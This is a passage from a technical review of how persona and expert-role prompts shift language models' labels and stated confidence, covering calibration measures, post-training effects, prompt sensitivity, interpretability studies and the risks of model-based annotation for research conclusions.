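The rest of the dispute is about how personas should be used, and better data won't resolve it. If a persona reproduced the judgements of the bill's supporters exactly, a researcher could run it beside an equally faithful opponent persona to find out which posts divide the two camps. But a forum would mislead its members if it used the supporter persona alone to moderate a debate about the bill and told them the filter was neutral. The persona's accuracy would also make the filter's bias more effective.

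## How roles change stated confidence and calibration

Teams often ask a model for a confidence score with each label so that people can check the doubtful ones. A role can make this check less effective without changing any labels. If "You are an expert in content moderation" leads the model to write "95% sure" where it would have written "80% sure", fewer posts reach a human reviewer, even though the labels are no more accurate.

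### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

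ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model labels ten posts. It gives six labels with 90% confidence and gets four of them right (66.7%), a gap of 23.3 points. It gives the other four with 60% confidence and gets three right (75%), a gap of 15 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 23.3 + 0.4 × 15 = 20 points. The overall gap, between an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 70%, is 8 points, because the overconfidence in the first group is partly canceled by the underconfidence in the second. The ECE is always at least as large as the overall gap.

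In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, a model with a neutral prompt labels 700 correctly and states 80% confidence in every label, so the ECE is 10 points. Adding an expert role changes none of the labels but raises the stated confidence to 95%, which increases the ECE to 25 points. Someone who trusts the new confidence score will expect 50 mistakes and get 300. A team that reviews every label whose stated confidence is below 90% would check all 1,000 posts under the neutral prompt but none under the expert role.

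A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If the model stated 70% every time, the ECE would be zero, but the score wouldn't help find the 300 mistakes. Researchers therefore also report an AUC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. A score unrelated to whether answers are right has an AUC of 0.5. A role that added ten points to every score could make the ECE much worse without changing the AUC.

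### Three kinds of confidence

Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. A second kind of confidence is the output probability of the label. For "Only an idiot would vote for this bill", the model gave "No" a rescaled probability of 55% under the neutral prompt, so its confidence in that label is 55%. A third kind is agreement across repeated answers, so if 11 of 20 runs produce "No", the confidence is also 55%. Measuring agreement takes many runs, but it works for models that don't return probabilities, and researchers can also compute it across several prompts or models.

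For the same post the model might well write "90%", since the written number need not match the other two. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that in the open model Gemma, internal activity at the line break after the answer explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what token probabilities explained. Stated confidence also depends on the form of the question. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when the prompt asked for words, 27% when it offered the chance to abstain, and 80% when it asked for a number.

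Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, compared all three kinds of confidence on a yes-or-no labelling task. They asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair of variables in six published causal diagrams. For the five larger models, the average AUC was 0.77 for agreement across five prompts, 0.58 for output probabilities and 0.45 for stated confidence. An AUC below 0.5 means the models tended to state more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. When a model reversed cause and effect, it stated at least 80% confidence in 85% of cases.

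Kumar and colleagues caution that the advantage of agreement is not statistically significant, but their test could hardly have found it significant with only six data sets. The smallest possible *p*-value was 0.031, and correcting for the six pairs among their four confidence measures (they also tried agreement between models) raises that to 0.1875, the lowest value they report.

### Experts, laypeople and strangers

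Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on roles and confidence in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o at temperature zero on physics, chemistry and biology questions. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA. Each prompt contained ten questions, and the model estimated how many would be answered correctly, so an estimate of 8 counts as 80% confidence.

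The roles were an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person". All three models followed the stereotypes, giving high estimates for the expert and low ones for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the random person, while Claude's were fairly balanced. Accuracy stayed roughly the same across roles, which is consistent with the small effects of expert roles in larger studies of accuracy.

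To measure the shift, Xu and colleagues adapted a score from research on people:

Overplacement = (confidence in other − accuracy of other) − (confidence in self − accuracy of self)

Suppose a model with no role estimates 6 out of 10 and gets 5 right, so it is 10 points overconfident. When the role is an expert, it estimates 9 and still gets 5 right, which is 40 points too many. The overplacement score is 40 − 10 = +30. For a layman with an estimate of 3 and 5 right answers, the score is −20 − 10 = −30. (In people, overplacement normally means an inflated view of oneself compared with others. Here the subtraction runs the other way, so a positive score means that the model rates the character too highly compared with itself.)

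The "accuracy of other" in this formula is the model's own accuracy while it plays the character, and no real experts or laypeople took the test. That makes the score hard to interpret. A real layman who guessed at four-option questions on graduate chemistry would get about 2.5 out of 10, so a model that estimates 3 has made a good prediction about laymen. Under this formula, the estimate is still a large error, because the model answered as well as before when told to be a layman. The mismatch could equally be explained by the model's failure to answer as a layman would.

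The wording of the prompts makes this reading more likely. The prompt for the answers began "You are a" followed by the role. The prompt for the confidence estimate described a third party, "A", as an expert or layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. A model that follows this instruction predicts A's score, not its own. The results support the claim that models predict higher scores for experts than for laymen on questions where playing either role makes little difference to the model's own score. This is narrower than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expert personas easily inflate models' confidence.

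A second set of prompts, which involved no third party, began with a description such as "You are a Black female in the 25–39 age group" and asked how many questions "you" can answer correctly. Llama and Claude underestimated their accuracy for every demographic group, by more for women than for men or non-binary people, and by more for people under 25 or over 54 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. Accuracy again changed very little. The findings on race are unclear because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, while its conclusion describes it as underconfident.

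Even when the question says "you", a model playing a 60-year-old may still be predicting how a 60-year-old would do rather than its own accuracy. But labelling prompts would normally ask this way, and here the model's stated confidence changed with persona details that have no bearing on whether its answers are right.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues also propose a general remedy for overconfidence, called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks only how many it can answer correctly. A separate prompt asks for the answers. They guess that producing an answer leads the model to state a standard level of confidence, however hard the question is, but they didn't test this.

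Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the ECE fell from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o, compared with an ordinary prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence together. (The published averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped, so the text credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction that belongs to Claude. GPT-4o's was 43%.) The gains came from the hard questions, and on some easy ones the method did harm:

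| ECE, ordinary prompt → separate prompts | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school biology | 2.1 → 10.3 | 2.3 → 11.3 | 2.9 → 6.1 |
| College biology | 1.4 → 17.1 | 4.2 → 17.1 | 4.0 → 3.6 |
| Expert chemistry | 50.7 → 22.2 | 51.8 → 21.7 | 48.5 → 16.1 |

The models got around 90% of the biology questions right in the first two rows, so their usual high confidence already roughly matched their accuracy. A method that mostly lowers confidence will improve calibration only where a model is overconfident, and will worsen it elsewhere. GPT-4o's estimates also varied by question set, though, from 99% on high school biology to 51% on expert chemistry, where its accuracy was 38%.

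For Llama and GPT-4o, part of the improvement comes from asking the model about ten questions at once instead of one. Xu and colleagues tried a quiz-style prompt in which the model answers ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. Compared with the ordinary prompt, this lowered the average ECE from 27.0 to 24.7 points for Llama and from 23.2 to 17.9 for GPT-4o, but raised it from 33.2 to 38.7 for Claude. Separating the answers from the score estimate lowered the quiz-style ECE by 10.2 points for Llama, 24.9 for Claude and only 4.7 for GPT-4o.

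On 100 open-ended questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 87% under the ordinary prompt, but it got only 31% right. With separate prompts, its confidence averaged 25% and it got 36% right. Xu and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6 points for the separate prompts, which can't be correct because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 11 points. That gap is still much smaller than the 56 points under the ordinary prompt.

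The method has two drawbacks for labelling. It gives one estimate for ten items, which doesn't help a reviewer decide which of the ten to check. And it offers no protection against roles, since Xu and colleagues used it in all their persona experiments and the estimates still followed the stereotypes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a different separation that does give a score for each item. The model answers first, and a later prompt shows it the question and its own answer and asks it to choose from ten phrases running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". (Whether a model then acts on its confidence is another matter, as the experiments with scoring rules showed.)

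### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

An expert role resembles a compliment, and compliments raise stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks before eight classification tasks, including grammar, paraphrase and general knowledge. The remarks included praise, such as "You are a genius", criticism, such as a complaint that the model's last answer was full of mistakes, and irrelevant comments, for example about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues correlated these ratings with the probability of the chosen answer.

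| Text added | Stated confidence | Correlation with output probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to match the output probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the output probabilities. Explicitly requesting that stated confidence match those probabilities had no significant effect on either the confidence or the link.

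The rises are small, at most 4 points on a scale of 100, and much of the rise with praise may not be due to the praise itself. Irrelevant remarks alone raised confidence by 2.3 points, compared with 3.8 for praise, a difference of only about 1.5 points. A study that finds an expert role raises stated confidence by 2 or 3 points would therefore need to test filler text before attributing the rise to the expertise. With a Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons, only three changes remain significant: the higher confidence with praise, and the weaker correlations with criticism and with irrelevant remarks.

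Zhang and colleagues ran this test on only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model names and prompt format suggest that these were versions without instruction tuning, which may not treat "You are a genius" as a remark addressed to them. The results also don't include accuracy for each remark, so they can't show how much calibration worsened.

The low correlations have a simple partial explanation. Across the 30 models in the wider study, stated scores often bunched near the top of the scale, and a model that writes 8 or 9 for nearly everything can't distinguish its surer answers from its less sure ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to recover finer differences. The prompt makes the model begin its confidence with "0.", and the researcher reads the probability of each possible next digit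 *d*:

*c* = Σ P(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. If a role raised the probability of 9 to 90%, the confidence would rise to 0.94, even though 9 is the most probable digit in both cases.

Stated confidence can help when combining a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per item from GPT-4.1 nano and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. This gave 78.3% accuracy on the eight tasks, compared with 73.1% for a plain majority vote.

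### Steady but wrong

Ordinary rewording seems to disturb stated confidence much less than one might expect. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, factual questions with ten versions of the instruction, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence scores across the versions:

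Robustness = 1 − average standard deviation

Stated confidence had a robustness score of 0.986, so it typically varied by only 1.4 points. Rewording the request for confidence instead lowered robustness to 0.913, a typical variation of 8.7 points. The seven versions of that request used different scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked for a phrase instead of a number. Some of the extra variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. The conversion table counts "Almost certain" as 95%, so a model that switches to that phrase from "100%" is recorded as 5 points less confident.

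Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence was steady on average, but they compared it only between prompts that produced the same answer, which excluded 36% of the prompts on PopQA's obscure questions. Confidence may well vary more when the answer changes. It can also vary widely on individual questions despite a steady average. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, the Mistral model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

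Most importantly, a model's stated confidence can stay the same when the prompt changes and still be badly calibrated. A model that always writes "95%" would be perfectly robust, however often its answers were wrong. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 15 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 61 on PopQA.

*Look It Up* (2025) provides a little evidence from newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their confidence in answers to 100 queries under two wordings of the request, with and without web search. Scores under the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But a uniform shift doesn't affect a correlation. If one wording added 15 points to every score, as the expert role did in the invented example, the correlation would be 1.

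### Contested labels and current models

Neither Xia and colleagues nor *Look It Up* included roles among the wordings, and the three models in the main tests by Xu and colleagues all date from the first half of 2024. Wang and colleagues collected stated confidence from newer models, but always with an expert role in the prompt. None of this work shows how a role affects calibration in a current frontier model. Nor does it include the simplest test, which is to label the same posts under a neutral prompt, filler text and an expert role, and ask each time, in identical words, how likely the label is to be right.

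The nearest evidence on contested labels comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that assigning personality roles shifted the log odds of the label "hate speech". That shift doesn't show whether confidence matched accuracy more or less closely.

Calibration is also harder to define for such labels. Suppose six of ten annotators call the post about the bill toxic. The ideal confidence in "toxic" is 100% if the majority label counts as the truth, but 60% if confidence means the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would agree. An ECE computed from majority labels would penalise a model for stating 60%, even though that number describes the annotators better.

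A viewpoint role also changes the confidence a model should state. If nine in ten of the bill's opponents would call the post toxic, a model playing an opponent should raise its confidence from 60% to 90%. The same rise under an expert role would need a different justification, such as labels from experienced moderators who agree with each other more than the original annotators did.

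## Why role instructions move labels, and whether the effects carry over

A role instruction can change a label because of what the role means, or simply because the prompt's wording is different. The table gives four explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Author selection: the role makes the model write like one kind of author in its training text | Roles already shift answers before post-training |
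| Obedience: post-training teaches the model to act on role text | Roles have little effect before post-training and much more after it |
| Added text: the extra words distract the model or push the question further down | Filler of the same length shifts answers as much as the role |
| Borderline items: the two labels were nearly tied | Any rewording flips the same items |

Testing the same personas on a model before and after post-training separates author selection from obedience. Comparing the role with filler of equal length, or replacing one word of the role with another, separates both from the added-text explanation because the length stays fixed. A researcher can separate a role's meaning from borderline flipping by comparing the role with plain rewordings on the same items and checking which way the labels move. A meaningful role should push similar items in the same direction,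 while near-ties could break either way. Varying the length of the filler separates the effect of added text from borderline flipping, because distraction should grow with length.

The borderline explanation predicts which labels will change but doesn't explain why the log odds moved, so it is compatible with the other three explanations. But in the larger models that Civelli and colleagues tested, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged more attacks on their own side than the other personas did. Neither near-ties between labels nor extra words in the prompt would produce that pattern.

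### Personas before and after post-training

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared seven open base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained, with the post-trained versions of the same models. They varied 57 persona attributes, including age, country, occupation and risk tolerance, using short statements such as "You accept moderate risk". The models chose between two answers to questions about opinions, everyday decisions and whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Only the questions about acceptable behaviour resemble contested labelling tasks.

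They define a persona effect as a difference in log odds when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same:

effect = log odds of A with one attribute value − log odds of A with another

The gain is the multiplier that turns the effect before training into the effect after it:

effect after training ≈ gain × effect before training

Suppose a model is asked whether the post "Only an idiot would vote for this bill" is toxic. In this invented example, the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% when answering as a supporter of the bill and 45% when answering as an opponent. The log odds are +0.20 and −0.20, so the persona effect, which is the difference between them, is 0.40. After post-training, the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the log odds are +0.80 and −0.80, and the effect is 1.60. The gain is 1.60 ÷ 0.40 = 4. If the base model's persona effect on another post is 0.25,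 a gain of 4 predicts an effect of 1.00 after post-training.

The supporter answers "Yes" and the opponent answers "No" both before and after training, so a large gain doesn't necessarily mean more labels flip. Training may have made the model more decisive about everything.

Across the seven pairs, the average effect after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its size before. The change also differed between attributes. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example responses strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

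Zhou and colleagues estimated the gains from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Multiplying the base model's effects by a single gain per model accounted for 62% to 79% of the squared effects after training. This is good evidence against a pure obedience explanation, because much of the personas' effect in a trained model was already present in the base model. The result fits author selection, but it doesn't show that the effects come from imitating particular kinds of writer. The rest of the squared effects could include effects that post-training created, since a multiplier can't produce an effect where the base model had none.

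*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a little support for the same view. It reports that a model needed many more worked examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if the model had learned the personas in training and had to work out the reversed labels from the prompt.

Giving each combination of attribute and question type its own gain improved predictions only slightly. In OLMo-3, where the improvement was largest, the typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. The improvement was statistically significant in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 but not in the other five pairs.

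For three model families, Zhou and colleagues also examined the stages of post-training separately. They measured how much of the error from assuming that a stage changed nothing remained when they instead scaled all the effects by a single gain. The gain left 63% to 97% of the error for fine-tuning on example responses, but only 22% to 31% for the next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Fine-tuning therefore seems to alter which attributes matter, while preference training mostly makes all the effects stronger or weaker together.

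### Carrying a measurement to another model or prompt

Gains carried over poorly between models, so a team that has measured them once probably can't skip most of the work for its next model. Zhou and colleagues tested all 42 ways of using one pair's gains to predict another's. With one adjustment for overall strength, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single shared gain in 40 cases, significantly so in 29. A second adjustment, which let the borrowed differences between attributes shrink towards zero, removed the significant losses, but the median improvement was only 0.03 points, where a point is 1% of the squared effects. OLMo-3's own gains improved its predictions by 3.1 points, while gains borrowed from the other pairs improved them by an average of 0.19.

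The persona effects carried over better than the gains did. After rescaling, one trained model's effects accounted for a median of 47% of another's. Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1 share a base model, and Tülu-3's effects accounted for 70% of Llama-3.1's. One pair is weak evidence, but it again suggests that much of the effect comes from pretraining.

Old measurements also became less useful when the prompt was reworded, which included describing the persona in the third person instead of addressing it as "you". In all six model pairs tested, measuring the gains again worked better than reusing the old ones with one strength adjustment. When two adjustments were allowed, new measurements were significantly better in only three pairs. Old measurements often remained useful when Zhou and colleagues changed only the worked examples in the prompt, or set the questions in a different country.

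The correlations between the old and new gains were 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because all the gains shared a large average. Subtracting that average lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63, so a researcher who compared only the original gains might have missed the problem.

With eight questions per attribute, reusing the old gains with two adjustments usually gave better predictions than updating them with new measurements. With 64 questions per attribute, updating gave better predictions in all 12 settings, but it required about 36,700 prompts per model pair.

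An attribute's effect in a short persona is also a poor guide to its effect in a full biographical profile. In base models, an attribute inside such a profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. The surrounding details may change what the attribute implies, or the profile's length may dilute the effect, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Responsiveness and human answers

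A model whose answers change more with the persona can be a worse stand-in for different kinds of people. Zhou and colleagues used US survey data to compare versions of the same model from before and after post-training. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas matched human answers less well. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5, where the more responsive version's loss was 1.41 nats (natural-log units) higher. This means that it gave the answers people chose about a quarter of the probability that the other version did, as a geometric average.

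The more responsive version was always the trained one, so the comparison can't show that responsiveness caused the poor match. Most of the mismatch seems to come from overconfidence, because recalibrating each model with a single temperature, fitted to human answers, reduced the disadvantage to at most 0.005 nats. In the bill example, dividing the trained model's log odds by 4 would turn its 69% and 31% back into 55% and 45%.

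Recalibration can't fix a model's predictions when they put groups in the wrong order. If a model predicts that younger people agree with a statement more than older people when the survey shows the opposite, adjusting the temperature shrinks the predicted difference without reversing it. On a separate set of survey questions, the models got the direction of group differences right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. So a model given a viewpoint persona can produce sensible probabilities and still be wrong about which group would object more to a post.

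### Trained behaviour and recalled knowledge

Hu and colleagues attribute the mixed results of expert roles to when the model learned the skill a task needs. In their account, roles help with skills taught in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, because roles work through the same habits of following instructions. Roles harm recall of facts from pretraining because they put the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

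This fits the losses on MMLU, the rise in refusals with the safety role, and evidence that roles compete with other instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a persona cut the odds that a response met a stated requirement to about an eighth. Adjusting for response length barely changed the odds ratio (from 0.124 to 0.127), so longer answers don't explain the drop.

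The division of tasks is less convincing. Hu and colleagues list reasoning without examples among the abilities that come from pretraining and that roles damage, yet long expert roles raised the MT-Bench reasoning score by 0.40 points out of ten, a gain they attribute to better structure. They treat science questions, which improved, as a matter of format, and humanities questions, which got worse by 0.20, as a matter of knowledge, but both kinds need knowledge and a well-organised answer. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, and an explanation chosen after seeing the scores can fit almost any pattern.

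Hu and colleagues also state that models learn to follow personas during instruction tuning. This claim is too strong, because the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested responded to personas without instruction tuning. Post-training usually strengthens persona effects and rearranges some of them.

Their results for reasoning-distilled models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, suggest a different cause. The table averages the MT-Bench scores of the two models in the three categories that improved. The middle column is the average over all 12 personas.

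| Category | Default prompt | Average persona | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
| Science and engineering | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |

The average persona produced most of the expert persona's gain in reasoning and coding, and slightly more than the expert's gain in science. Expertise can't be the main reason if a storyteller helps nearly as much as a software engineer. Hu and colleagues propose that any long, structured context triggers the reasoning the model learned through distillation, since the training data consisted largely of reasoning, code and science.

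That would be a version of the added-text explanation in which the extra words help. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a paragraph of neutral filler. The practical advice in the long personas might also help, regardless of who the persona is. The scores are noisy too, with standard errors of about one point for coding under the default prompt. The same personas lowered both models' accuracy on MMLU, where the scoring gave them no chance to reason.

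### Why rewording can move an answer

None of this explains why a model would react to a change that leaves the meaning alone. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, published an analysis in April 2026 that starts from the hidden state. This is the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer of the network. If two prompts have hidden states that differ by Δ*h*, the change in the log probability of the answer is approximately

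Δ ln P(answer) ≈ *g* · Δ*h*

where *g* is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. The size of the change can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

|Δ ln P(answer)| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

If the gradient has length 0.01 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the limit is 0.7, which is enough to double the answer's probability. The actual change could still be zero if the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient.

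Liu and Chu tested 11 small models on 12 prompt templates from Zhuo and colleagues. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. In an image classifier they examined for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of the layers. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, which makes different answers possible. Within each model family, a higher limit was also associated with a higher PromptSensiScore.

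The comparison with the image classifier is shaky because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances but used raw distances for the language models. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, so raw distances can grow even if the angle between two prompts stays the same. Also, a large upper limit makes sensitivity possible but does not cause it.

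They tested causation by making the two hidden states equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the differences in output. But this comes close to giving the later layers the same prompt twice, so it would probably reduce the differences whatever caused them.

They also found that in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the answer token's raw score than the question did. This doesn't necessarily mean the template changed the answers, because a template that raises the scores of A, B, C and D equally would add to that variation without changing the log odds or any answer.

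On this analysis, a role should move the probabilities at least a little, since every rewording does. Labels flip where two options were nearly tied, and disagreement among human coders only partly predicts where that happens. Across the 64 prompt versions that Nakamura and colleagues tried, the link between a model's instability and coder disagreement varied in strength, and even in direction, from model to model. They estimate that adding a role raised agreement by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for explicit classification rules.

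### Locating a persona inside the model

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) held prompt length constant and traced the effect of a single word through a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave the model MMLU questions with personas that differed by only one token, such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". Negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones, so the word's meaning had a tiny effect.

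To find where the effect arises, they took questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another. They then copied one component's activity from the correct run into the incorrect run (activation patching) and checked whether the right answer's score rose. Patching had the largest effects in the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and the middle attention layers, which move information between tokens. Swapping activity between "good student" and "sharp student" had a smaller effect than swapping between less similar personas.

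Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers build up the meaning of the persona and the middle layers use it to choose an answer. This is reasonable, but the prompts differ at only one token, so some early effect at that position is bound to appear. They also selected questions on which the answer changed, so many were probably near-ties.

Another way to rule out prompt length as the cause is to add a role without adding words. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) computed a model's average internal activity on requests that a chemist, for example, might make, and subtracted its average activity on general requests. They added the difference, called a role vector, to the model's activity while it answered MMLU questions. They tested 29 roles on seven models of up to 9 billion parameters and report better performance in the role's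 own field, especially in the larger models.

It is doubtful that expertise caused the gains. In Qwen-7B, the strongest mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 30%. An electronics technician vector raised it by the same amount, and a geneticist vector by nearly as much. No psychologist vector improved accuracy in psychology. Potertì and colleagues also chose the best layer and token position for each role using the same questions on which they reported results, which inflates the gains. They also used the vectors to change what the model said a meaningless symbol represented. Only 16% of the vectors that improved accuracy produced an explanation related to the intended role.

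Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors more carefully, by comparing a model's activity on the same questions with and without a role. The vectors were stable across repeated runs and distinguished even a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law. Adding them raised the share of coherent answers that were fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 7.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. An ordinary role prompt did at least as well as the vectors in Qwen and about 20 points better in Llama.

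These results show that a role has a distinct internal representation, which counts against the idea that it is only extra text. They also show that finding a representation doesn't establish how much it controls the output. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured how much the answers sounded like the role, not whether they were correct. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Persona prompts could considerably change the empathy scores of a model's responses while barely changing its activity along the internal direction the researchers had identified with empathy, so a persona can evidently affect the output through several internal mechanisms.

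The most direct evidence on knowledge comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B detailed system prompts for historical characters, such as Darwin in 1882, and the model identified itself as the character every time they asked. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They applied it to false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and to false statements the character would have rejected.

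Role prompts changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's truth scores, though the scores did differ between falsehoods the character believed and other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues also induced characters with short biographical questions and answers. Neutral facts of the same length didn't reproduce the pattern, so added text wasn't the cause. Even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved the scores for believed falsehoods only 5% of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. They caution that the probe may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

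If expert roles work the same way, they change a model's answers without changing its knowledge. The probe can't establish whether this is true for contested labels, which may have no single true answer for the model to represent.

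## Controlling the variation and correcting for it

Researchers who label text with a model usually want to count the labels or compare groups, for example to find out whether supporters or opponents of a bill write more toxic posts. A role or rewording that changes the labels can also change that conclusion.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. Their 37 labelling tasks came from published social science and included stance, hate speech and political ideology. They had 18 models label the texts with 199 prompts, five to seven per task, and then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of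 model and prompt, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

Someone who wants a particular result can try many combinations and report only one that produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some combination reversed its direction in 68.3%. When the choice was restricted to the seven best models, the 94.4% fell to 69.7% and the 98.1% fell to 68.1%.

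These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. Each task had at least 90 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be at least one false positive 99% of the time. The real combinations aren't independent, since they label the same texts, but the 94.4% still reflects a dishonest researcher's freedom to choose among combinations more than how badly the models label.

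An honest researcher who picked one reasonable combination and reported the result would have reached the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases with the best models and 50% with the smallest. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant result for 26% of the hypotheses where there was no true difference. Random labels did so only about 8% of the time, so GPT-4o's errors must have been more common in one of the groups being compared.

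Errors were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, where a second set of human labels might also have changed the conclusion. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their results provide little evidence about contested labels. They varied the prompts' wording, detail and worked examples but did not test roles separately.

According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a model that is 95% accurate can produce biased estimates if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

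Suppose supporters and opponents of a bill each write 1,000 posts, and 200 in each group are toxic. A model labels 1,900 of the 2,000 posts correctly, but its 100 errors all label harmless posts by opponents as toxic. The toxicity rate calculated from its labels is 30% for opponents and 20% for supporters, a statistically highly significant difference, even though the true rate is 20% in both groups.

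### Leaving the role out

The easiest remedy is to replace the role with the labelling criteria. The role "You are an expert in content moderation" does not define toxicity. A prompt could instead say, "A post is toxic if it insults a person or a group of people. Criticism of a bill or a party does not count." Under this rule, "Only an idiot would vote for this bill" is toxic because it insults the bill's supporters.

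Stating criteria doesn't help a researcher choose between two reasonable definitions. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four models label whether 2,459 YouTube replies were rational. They used one study's coding instructions, three rewordings of them, and instructions from another study. The other study's instructions led the models to call more replies rational. The rewordings mattered much less than the choice of model.

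Sometimes a role has to stay in the prompt, for instance when a forum's assistant has a name and a personality. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to stop irrelevant persona details from affecting answers. In the first, they told the model that its answers should reflect the persona's relevant knowledge and that irrelevant attributes should not affect their quality. In the second, they had the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in the persona. The third combined the two.

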